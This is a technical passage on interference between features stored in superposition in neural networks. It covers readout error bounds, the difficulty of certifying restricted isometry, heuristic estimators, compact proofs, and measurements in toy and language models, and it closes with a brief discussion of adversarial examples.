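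The same method checks the uniform guarantee for a whole layer. The total error of readout i is the interference plus (cᵢᵢ − 1)zᵢ, so its worst case is the sum of the k largest magnitudes in row i after subtracting 1 from the diagonal entry. The given readouts keep every error below ε on every allowed input exactly when this sum is below ε in every row. If some rows fail, better readout vectors may exist. The sum is a convex function of rᵢ, and a linear program can minimise it separately for each feature. The minimum values show whether any linear readouts would work for a given matrix of feature directions.

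### Means and covariances

A worst case of 3.3 does not reveal how often large interference occurs. That requires information about which features occur together. Let z̄ⱼ be the mean of zⱼ over the inputs, and let Cov(zⱼ, zₗ) be the covariance of two feature values. Averages add however the terms are related, so the interference on feature i has mean

Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ z̄ⱼ.

Subtracting this mean from the interference, squaring the result and averaging each product gives the variance

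Σⱼ≠ᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ cᵢₗ Cov(zⱼ, zₗ).

Both formulas are exact, and neither requires independence. A constant offset in the readout can remove the mean. If feature i tends to occur with the features that interfere with it, the mean interference differs between inputs with and without feature i, so the calculation has to be done separately for each group.

The variance limits how often the interference is far from its mean. If it differs from its mean by at least t on a fraction q of the inputs, those inputs alone contribute at least qt² to the variance. So q is at most the variance divided by t², which is Chebyshev's inequality.

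Suppose that each of the million features is active with probability 50/1,000,000, always with value 1, and that the features are uncorrelated. For random directions, the squared overlaps in a row sum to about 244, so the variance of the interference is about 244 × 0.00005, or 0.0122. This equals k/d, the variance from the earlier sections, but here the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. By Chebyshev's inequality, the interference differs from its mean by at least 1/2 on at most 4.9 per cent of inputs. The variance alone allows no better bound, because interference that is 1/2 or −1/2 equally often on 4.9 per cent of inputs, and zero on the rest, has the same variance.

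This bound is informative about a single readout but not about all of them together, because up to 49,000 of the million readouts could be wrong on an average input. Guaranteeing that all million are right on 99 per cent of inputs, using Chebyshev's inequality and a union bound, would require a width of 20 billion.

The covariances are also hard to measure, because two unrelated features of this kind occur together on about one input in 400 million. A researcher can avoid estimating all 5 × 10¹¹ of them by using the activations h directly, since the variance of a readout rᵢ·h depends only on the d-by-d covariance matrix of h. But that variance includes the signal as well as the interference, and a finite sample gives only an estimate of it.

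### When overlaps and occurrences line up

Interference may not grow as √k when the covariance terms are nonzero. Suppose four features each overlap with a fifth by 0.1, and each is active, with value 1, on one input in 100. If they are independent, all four occur together on one input in 100 million, but if they always occur together, they shift the fifth readout by 0.4 on one input in 100. The mean interference is 0.004 in both cases, but the standard deviation doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 when the features always occur together.

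More generally, suppose k features have the same variance v, the same overlap u and the same correlation ρ with one another. The variance of their combined interference is

vu²k(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The standard deviation grows as √k when ρ = 0, and eventually in proportion to k for any fixed positive ρ. With k = 50 features, a correlation of ρ = 0.02 doubles the variance compared with ρ = 0.

Correlation between features increases interference only when their overlaps make the contributions add rather than cancel. If two of the four features overlap with the fifth by 0.1 and the other two by −0.1, their interference cancels exactly whenever all four occur together. A network could therefore reduce interference by giving features that often co-occur overlaps of opposite sign. Distinguishing this case from the harmful one requires knowing both the overlaps and the correlations.

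### Independent features

Independence gives much stronger bounds, by the same method as the tail bound for random directions. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p = k/m and then has the value 1. For any λ > 0,

P(interference ≥ t) ≤ exp(p Σⱼ≠ᵢ (exp(λcᵢⱼ) − 1) − λt).

This bound uses the actual overlaps in one row. For t = 1/2 in the example, the best λ is about 35. With that λ, the bound shows that large interference of either sign occurs on at most 0.016 per cent of inputs.

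| Assumption about the inputs | Share of inputs with interference of 1/2 or more |
|---|---|
| At most 50 active features, values between −1 and 1 | no limit below 100 per cent |
| Known variances, no correlations | at most 4.9 per cent |
| Independent features | at most 0.016 per cent |
| Interference exactly normal | 0.0006 per cent |

The last row is an approximation, not a bound for these inputs.

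Instead of independence, we can assume the weaker condition that the interference is subgaussian with some scale s. This means that the average of exp(λ(interference − mean)) is at most exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ, which implies that a deviation of at least t from the mean has probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2s²)). For rare features, s can be much larger than the standard deviation. A feature active on one input in 20,000 has a standard deviation of 0.007, but its smallest possible s is 0.22. Combining a million such bounds gives s = 3.5 for the interference, which puts no useful limit on the probability of a deviation of 1/2 or more. Assuming that the interference has an s close to its standard deviation amounts to assuming the tail bound.

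### Why restricted isometry is hard to check

Sorting the overlaps finds the worst case for a linear readout, because each feature contributes separately. Restricted isometry, the condition that guarantees sparse recovery, depends on whole sets of directions, so whether a direction is harmful depends on which others are in the set. For example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, every pair has a restricted isometry constant of 1/2, but all three sum to zero, which gives a constant of 1. For 50 active features, the relevant sets contain 100 directions, and a million features have about e¹⁰¹⁸ such sets.

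*Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) and *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proved that checking the condition is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that works for every matrix would therefore give fast algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones. Tillmann and Pfetsch showed that it is hard even to decide whether the constant for k directions is below 1. If the matrix is suitably scaled, this is the same as deciding whether every set of k directions is linearly independent. A single dependent set proves that the condition fails, but no comparably short proof that it holds is known for matrices in general.

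Approximate answers are also hard to get. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (Weed, 2017) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even when every matrix is known to be either good or far from good. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (Natarajan and Wu, 2014) and *Hidden Cliques and the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Koiran and Zouzias, 2012) reach similar conclusions by assuming, without proof, that certain graph problems are hard.

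NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so random matrices might still be easy to check. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification*, therefore studied certifiers that never accept a matrix that violates the restricted isometry condition and accept at least two thirds of random ones. Computing the largest overlap achieves this when k is at most of order √(d/log m), for a fixed restricted isometry constant. Random matrices usually satisfy the condition for k up to order d/log m, which leaves a wide range of k where the condition probably holds but this check cannot confirm it.

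Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, estimated how much computation closing this gap would take. They took a random matrix and altered it slightly so that one hidden combination of k directions nearly cancels. The altered matrix violates the condition, so a certifier has to tell it apart from an unaltered one. They proved that no test based on low-degree polynomials in the matrix entries can do this quickly. If, as conjectured, such tests are as good as any fast algorithm, the running time must be about m to the power k²/d, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

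An algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias matches this rate by checking only sets of some smaller size r. Averaging over all r-element subsets of a set of s unit vectors shows that

δₛ ≤ (s − 1)/(r − 1) · δᵣ.

For r = 2, this is the coherence bound. At a width of 85,000, random directions almost certainly satisfy δ₁₀₀ < 0.414, but the coherence bound on δ₁₀₀ is about 2.4. Even checking all e¹²³ sets of ten features would not bring the bound below 0.5, because one feature and the nine that overlap with it most already make δ₁₀ at least about 0.048.

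The hardness results are asymptotic and do not cover this example, where 100 is less than √d. They also do not rule out a short proof for a particular trained matrix with helpful structure, but there is no practical method for finding one at this size. Researchers can still check sparse recovery on a single input by finding a vector y that satisfies the conditions given earlier for ℓ1 minimisation.

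### Presuming independence

A researcher who can't prove a bound can still make an estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies estimates that assume E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] until someone finds a relationship between X and Y. Applied to interference, this assumption sets every unknown covariance to zero, which gives the variance k/d in the example. If the researcher then finds a group of features that occur together, they add those features' covariance terms back.

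One of their examples concerns primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so presuming independence suggests that x and x + 1 are both prime with probability about 1/ln² N. There would then be infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. That probability was calculated from the assumptions and doesn't include the chance that they are wrong. The failure rate of 0.0006 per cent for normally distributed interference has the same limitation.

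Shared inputs cause a similar error in a small logic circuit. Two AND gates each output 1 with an estimated probability of 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 47 per cent, for the circuit to output 1, but the gates share an input and the true probability is 25 per cent.

A valid correction can also make an estimate worse. The four features that always occur together, two with an overlap of 0.1 and two with −0.1, produce zero interference, but assuming independence gives a variance of 0.0004. Correcting only for the correlation between the first two raises the estimate to 0.0006, which is further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues accept that this can happen even to an ideal estimator. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, including linearity and consistency with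 proofs, and know of none that has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later added that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Recent work has produced estimators with proved accuracy for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output over normally distributed inputs from its weights, without running any inputs through the network. Its method, cumulant propagation, tracks the means and covariances of the activations from layer to layer, along with higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. The linear steps are exact in the same sense as the variance formula for interference, but the method approximates the activation functions with truncated series.

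For networks of width d and fixed depth, the method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time d/ε², provided ε is at most of order 1/d. Sampling takes time d²/ε² to reach the same error. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so the error for a particular trained network might be larger. The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

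The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where this work took place, hopes to extend it to trained networks by giving the estimator a description of their structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to obtain this estimate. If the conditions are in fact correlated, the product can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A later ARC post acknowledges that estimators of this kind can perform terribly when their assumptions fail. Its writer expects that some description of the missing structure would always repair them, but knows of no nontrivial case that ARC fully understands.

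### Proofs based on an explanation of the network

Another approach uses an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 transformers, each with one attention layer of width 32, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attended most strongly to the largest number and copied it to the output, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

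Each proof consists of a theorem and a calculation. The theorem establishes that the calculation always returns a lower bound on accuracy, and running the calculation on a particular network's weights gives the bound for that network. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the calculation assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving a bound. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of them.

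| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 per cent |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3 per cent |
| Also use the attention pattern and bound the rest | 2²¹ | 70.2 per cent |
| The same, with shared variables bounded separately | 2²¹ | 34.9 per cent |

The difference between the last two rows comes from how the proof adds two quantities that depend on the same variable. If y is either −1 or 1, the sum of y and −y is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −2. The better proof moves the average effect of the shared variable from one quantity to the other before taking minimums, which removes most of this error.

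Small errors without a known structure caused a larger problem. The matrix that determines attention is a product of several matrices, and its largest component is about 600 times as large as the next. Replacing the product with this component therefore causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that made the proof longer.

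Interference behaves the same way. Suppose a neuron adds up the readouts of 100 features in the illustrative layer, with 50 features active. The typical interference on the sum is about 1.1. The exact worst case is about 33, found by adding the 100 readout vectors and then summing the 50 largest overlaps with the result. Adding the worst cases of the 100 separate readouts gives about 330, because it assumes a different worst input for each one. A ReLU between the readouts and the sum prevents us from combining the vectors first, so each further layer can make the bound looser.

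Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates like those Christiano and colleagues study. Later work on compact proofs has also been limited to small networks. For example, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer that learned the operation of a finite group. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations, because a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

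### Certified bounds for language models

Researchers have certified bounds on single layers of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the largest difference in any coordinate between a layer's activations and their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder. This tests whether the learned features account for the activations, a premise that every bound on interference relies on. The bound covers a continuous region of activations around a sentence and versions of it with synonyms swapped in. An automated verifier proves an upper limit on the largest difference, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit.

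In GPT-2, the certified difference was typically below 1 in layer 1 and grew in later layers. The lower limit grew too, so the increase did not come only from a loose proof. Adding the verifier's bound to the training objective of the layer 6 autoencoder reduced the certified difference by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word after 21 per cent of single-synonym replacements.

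The verifier cannot yet track a region of inputs through the whole network, so Ladner and Althoff construct a new region at each layer from the activations that the sentence variants produce there. As a result, the certificates for separate layers do not combine into a guarantee for the whole network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses similar verifiers to find small subnetworks with guaranteed behaviour, reports the same obstacle for state-of-the-art models.

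## What trained networks show

The guarantees for readouts assume random feature directions, few active features, bounded feature values, and overlaps whose signs are unrelated to which features occur together. Training does not enforce any of these conditions, so researchers must measure whether trained networks meet them. Small networks are the easiest to study because their features are known in advance. Researchers can also use them to study the more basic question of whether training makes individual neurons handle several features at all.

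### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Shi and colleagues follow this question through three papers with the same senior author. In the first, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that assigns one feature to each neuron can compute 50 features perfectly but ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

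The advantage turned out to come from interference in the set-up itself. A fixed random matrix embedded the features in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output, where each feature's readout picked up a little of the others. In *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training a plain network on the target

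ReLU(z) + Mz,

where the matrix M records the overlaps between the embedding directions. A network can lower its loss by fitting part of the linear term Mz, without computing any extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even when they started from a network trained with the mixing term. It was largest at a mixing scale near 0.03, which is about the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions. However, these curves come from single training runs. A hand-built network that fits only the mixing term reproduced the pattern but not the full drop in loss, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

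In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and compared different losses. Each of the 100 features was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average, with values between −1 and 1. Under squared error, the network again learned half the features and dropped the rest. The standard deviation of the error across features was 0.999 times its mean, close to the 1 expected if half the features were computed perfectly and half were ignored. When the loss used a power between 2.5 and 8, this ratio fell to 0.028–0.046, so the network handled all the features about equally well. The results barely varied across ten training runs.

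The exponent in the loss matters because interference produces many small errors, while dropping a feature produces a few large ones. One error of 0.5 and a hundred errors of 0.05 have the same total squared error, 0.25, but the single error has a hundred times the total fourth-power error. Under the fourth-power loss, the solution that drops half the features has 28 times the loss of the trained network, equivalent to errors about 2.3 times as large.

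Each neuron in the trained network served 10 to 12 features, with weights of about 0.34 from those features and −0.02 from the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the strongest. The network also scaled its outputs to about 0.81 of the correct values, which reduces leakage into absent features.

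They then replaced the learned pattern of connections with random ones. Random patterns had 1.7 to 2 times the trained network's loss, but rearranging them to even out the overlaps reduced this to about 1.12 times. Random directions are therefore a slightly pessimistic model of this network, which spreads its interference more evenly than random connections do. The result covers one layer and one simple task, and nobody has shown that the same code appears in deeper networks or still works despite the errors that several layers would add.

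Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks to test how such codes behave on the worst input. They calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes undetectable. The table is for networks with twice as many features as neurons, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature on every input if fewer features are active than the value shown.

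| Width | Trained with fourth-power loss | Trained with squared error | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

The networks trained with squared error fail as soon as two features are active, because they represent some features with very short vectors, whose signal is too weak to distinguish from the interference. For random directions, the limit on simultaneously active features grows almost exactly as √d, as expected from the uniform guarantees for linear readouts. Training with the fourth-power loss raises the limit by one or two features, but the gain falls from 1.80 to 1.60 between widths 200 and 400. Borobia and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps, so they cannot tell whether the decline reflects a real ceiling or too little training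 of the widest networks.

Networks trained on squared error can still store features in overlapping directions, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did. But those models only had to reconstruct their inputs, whereas the networks here have to compute a new function of each feature.

### How close trained directions are to random ones

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use substitutes. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each vocabulary token as a feature. Its direction is the corresponding row of the language-model head, the matrix that turns the last activations into a score for every possible next token. They measured the overlaps between all pairs of rows in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell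 roughly as 1/d, as it does for random directions, but they describe the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line.

An average squared overlap near 1/d is weak evidence that feature directions are random. The Welch bound prevents the average from falling much below 1/d for any arrangement, so a value near 1/d shows only that the directions are not heavily crowded overall. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme example in which a million features are divided among 4,096 perpendicular directions, with about 244 features sharing each one. The features' average squared overlap equals the Welch bound exactly, but no decoder could distinguish features that share a direction.

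Liu and colleagues trained toy models to reconstruct up to 10,240 features of different frequencies. Frequent features had small, unusually even overlaps, while rare features were crowded together, in some cases with average squared overlaps near 1. The interference on a feature therefore depended on how common it was. A model that draws every feature's direction at random from the same distribution leaves out this dependence.

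They also proposed that interference explains why wider language models have lower loss. In the toy models that stored every feature, the loss fell approximately as 1/d for several different frequency distributions, and it grew in proportion to the number of active features. This matches the variance k/d of the interference on a single readout. For the language models, they fitted the formula

L = C/d^α + L₀,

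where L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent was α = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to 1, but they do not show that interference causes the loss. In all these families, wider models are also deeper, so the fitted exponent for width also includes any effect of depth. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate, in which case the exponent cannot be used to tell the two effects apart. Shi and colleagues add that the measurements concern only the language-model head. A stronger test would vary interference while holding width and depth fixed, then check whether the loss changes as predicted.

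Borobia and colleagues examined the inside of language models. They took 24 published sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and 16 output matrices from the feedforward layers of another model, with widths from 576 to 4,096 and 4.5 to 85 times as many directions as dimensions. For each feature, they calculated the least interference that any linear readout could achieve. If A is the matrix of feature directions, the leverage of feature i is

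hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ.

The leverages always sum to d. For a readout scaled to give 1 on feature i, the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps with the other features is 1/hᵢ − 1. Averaged over all features, this minimum equals the Welch bound when every leverage is d/m and rises as the leverages become more unequal.

Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of this bound. The trained matrices were all above it, by 0.55 to 20 per cent. If features are uncorrelated and equally variable, a 20 per cent excess in the squared overlaps raises the typical interference by only about 10 per cent. Random directions therefore approximate the average interference in these dictionaries well.

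The approximation is worse for the most vulnerable features. A separate condition on the leverages gives a number of active features at which some feature is certain to be undetectable on some input, whatever linear readout and threshold are used. This number was 13 to 45 for the trained matrices, which is 4 to 40 lower than for matrices of random directions with the same shape. A theorem about random directions would therefore give too strong a guarantee for the trained matrices if it covered every feature and every input.

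The unevenness seems to come from what the language model learned. Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of sparse autoencoders trained with the same recipe, one for the language model SmolLM2-135M and one for a copy of it with random weights. The dictionaries for the random copy were at most 0.65 per cent above the bound, and those for the trained model exceeded it by more at all ten layers. This is the only such pair they know of.

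Leverage is calculated using the best readout for each feature instead of the feature's own direction, so a component that all directions share barely affects it, because the best readouts can cancel that component. The crowded directions that Garg and colleagues constructed, with cosines of about 0.9, would also score close to the Welch bound. The result therefore supports the estimate √(k/d) only when the readouts are well chosen and features occur independently.

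### The number and size of active features

None of these measurements shows how many features are active at once in a language model. In a sparse autoencoder, that number is usually a training setting, so it describes the dictionary rather than the network. The Pythia dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues studied, for example, were set to allow 64 active features per input. At the settings used to train the published dictionaries, the worst-case condition rules out nearly every feature, even for random directions.

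The exact number of weakly active features has little effect on a typical readout. When overlaps have random signs, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared feature values divided by d. Fifty features of value 1 contribute 50/d to this variance. Another 1,000 features of value 0.01 add only 0.1/d, although the same weak features made the bound for sparse recovery nearly useless. Uncertainty about the number of strong features matters more, since four times as many would double the typical size of the interference.

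Feature values in the small networks are bounded by design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim drew them between −1 and 1, and Liu and colleagues drew them between 0 and 2. The assumption of bounded values can fail in a language model such as Qwen3-4B, which has a few very large feature values. In a layer of width 4,096, a feature with a value of 100 typically causes interference of about 1.6 on each of the other readouts, which is more than the signal from a feature with a value of 1. Rescaling the values would not help, because it would shrink the ordinary features by the same factor.

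This problem has a simple remedy if only a few features are this large. Making all the other readout vectors perpendicular to a large feature's direction removes that feature's interference and uses only one of the 4,096 dimensions. The bounds for random directions can then apply to the remaining features, with a separate limit on their values.

### Overlaps that follow the data

The remaining assumption is that the sign of an overlap is unrelated to whether the two features occur together. Evidence from small networks clearly contradicts this. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models tended to store correlated features in perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, the models placed them close together, so that each increased the other's readout, and in the tightest cases merged them into one direction. Features that tended not to occur together were more likely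 to have negative overlaps.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a similar experiment with two groups of 100 features. Each input activated two features from the same group, so features from different groups were never active together. The trained network's most extreme overlaps, including very large negative ones, were between features from different groups. The coherence μ of a network like this can therefore reflect a pair of features that never interfere.

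*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) weights the overlap between two features by how often they are active together. For unit-length directions and features that are 0 or 1, this effective interference is the overlap multiplied by the probability that both features are active. Two features with an overlap of 0.5 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero, while two with an overlap of 0.05 that are active together on a tenth of inputs have an effective interference of 0.005. According to the paper, bounds based on the largest overlap are loose when the features most often active together have much smaller overlaps.

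Correlation can also make interference useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as prepositions, and used the presence of each word in a passage as a feature. They trained autoencoders to compress these features into a narrower layer and reconstruct them.

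In the simplest case, two features always occur together and are represented by the same vector, of length 1/√2. Each readout is then half its own feature's value plus half the other's, which adds up to the correct value. Half of every readout is interference, but treating it as noise would be a mistake. The arrangement fails only if one feature appears without the other, in which case both readouts give 1/2.

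The same happens on a larger scale when the feature values lie in a subspace of dimension d. A linear autoencoder of width d can then reconstruct every input exactly, by projecting onto that subspace. If aᵢ is the direction of feature i, the readout is correct and the interference equals

(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²) zᵢ,

so it is proportional to the signal. The squared lengths of the directions sum to d. With 10,000 words and a width of 200, their average is only 0.02, so on average 98 per cent of a reading would come from other words. Real text does not fit exactly into so few dimensions, and the part left over still behaves as error.

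This solution also needs much smaller weights. Separating the words with a ReLU requires directions of length close to 1, whose squared lengths sum to 10,000, compared with 200 for this solution. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, so it favours helpful interference. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in narrow autoencoders. The clusters became weaker at a width of 800 and returned when weight decay was added.

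The overlaps between features reflect which words occur together in the text. For example, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the autoencoder arranged the months' directions in a circle in calendar order. "December" raises the readout of "Christmas" when both are present, but if a passage mentions every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. A separately fitted linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance in the month features even though none of their directions were perpendicular.

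The reconstruction of words about the Beatles depended even more on interference. When the network received "Beatles" alone, it reconstructed almost none of it. In real passages, its reconstructions of the name and the band members' surnames explained more than half of the variance, because related words pushed the readouts up. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". When related words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU usually prevented a false reading.

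A noise model with variance k/d misses this systematic interference, which can help or harm depending on the input. It supports a feature's reading when the feature appears with the others it usually occurs with, but can produce a false reading when those others appear without it. Prieto and colleagues make the same point about new data whose correlations differ from those in training. Their autoencoders use single words as features and do not predict text, so the size of the effect in a language model remains unknown.

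Liu and colleagues expect related tokens to have positive overlaps in language models too. Since both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", training tends to push their directions closer together. The average squared overlap does not show this, because squaring removes the sign.

If feature directions were independent random draws, the pattern of overlap between features would be unrelated across networks trained from different starting points. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), by Stevinson and colleagues, tests this in small classifiers. They trained ten networks for each setting and compared the cosines between class directions across networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosines in two networks had a correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 when correlations linked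 all the classes. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the correlation when all the classes were linked was 0.92. Strongly correlated data thus determined most of the arrangement.

### Interference weights

Overlaps matter to a network's behaviour only if they change its output. A virtual weight connects two features in different layers and is the product of the matrices on the path between them. For a single readout, this is the inner product rᵢ·aⱼ. Because the path runs through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, some virtual weights, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights, are side effects of compression rather than connections that training favoured.

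Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight the network would have if it did not have to compress its features. The second is based on removing one virtual weight at a time and measuring the change in the loss. The weight is useful if the loss rises and interference otherwise. Both definitions require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, where the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

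In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were large and the interference weights were small. Two networks trained from different random seeds had matching useful weights but unrelated interference weights. The two kinds of weights were harder to tell apart when the network had to compute a more complicated function. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so they could not be distinguished by size alone. Olah and colleagues describe this work as very preliminary.

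In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. They described its feedforward layer with 4,096 learned features and expanded the whole network into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". It is the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever the weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. A researcher who inferred the network's behaviour from its largest weights would therefore describe a rule that the training text does not support.

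Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

½ E[Varₚ(a)].

Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the variance is computed using the model's probabilities p. If a weight adds a to the score of a single token with probability p, the variance is a²p(1 − p), so a large contribution to an implausible token has almost no effect. The most effective weights from "IN" scored about a thousand times higher than the one to "utions".

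The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, filters out much of the interference, as a threshold does for small readout errors. This helps explain how a language model can have large harmful overlaps and still predict well. Other paths through the network reliably give implausible tokens low scores, so removing the interference would do little to lower the training loss.

Turner and colleagues tested whether many weak weights add up to a large effect by removing them together, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text.

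| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45 per cent | 0.00015 |
| 70 per cent | 0.011 |
| 85 per cent | 0.070 |

A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss, and the model's training loss was about 3.3 nats. The first row covers roughly 149 million weights. Even tiny effects from these weights could have added up to a large change in predictions if they had all acted in the same direction, but their combined effect was almost zero. This measurement justifies treating this part of the network as negligible on ordinary text.

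The stronger weights are harder to sort. Nearly all of the most effective ones were helpful, and within each type of connection the strongest helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The middle range contained both helpful and harmful weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average and 12.7 per cent were inactive. This implies that there are far more helpful virtual weights than the network has parameters, which suggests to Turner and colleagues that tokens and learned features are not the best units for describing its computation. But they estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness.

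Some large contributions also cancel each other. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from position in the text, which has little to do with line breaks. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues found that when one of these contributions rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993, and their sum was nearly constant. Treating the two as independent noise would greatly overestimate the error.

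These results come from a tiny model with no normalisation layers, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Turner and colleagues expect their measures to scale poorly to the largest models. Some indirect evidence comes from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers found that many of its virtual weights go unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on ordinary text, but it could have one on an unusual input that activates both features.

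### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An adversarial example is an image or text that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference might be one cause. Gorton and Lewis develop this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), where they argue that interference is small on ordinary data but can be large in the worst case. They also argue that an attacker can change one feature's readout by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it.

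In the illustrative layer, suppose an attacker changes each of a million feature values by 0.0001. If the signs of the changes are random, a typical readout moves by about 0.0016. If every sign matches the sign of the corresponding overlap, the changes all push the readout the same way and it moves by about 1.25, more than the signal of a fully active feature. The attack works because it violates the assumption that only a few features are nonzero. An attacker limited to 50 active features could still cause interference of about 3.3, but only by making large and probably visible changes to the input.

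This calculation assumes the attacker can set every feature value directly. A real attacker controls pixels or words, and the earlier layers determine which combinations of feature values those inputs can produce. The limit on real attacks therefore depends on the whole network, not only on the overlaps in one layer.

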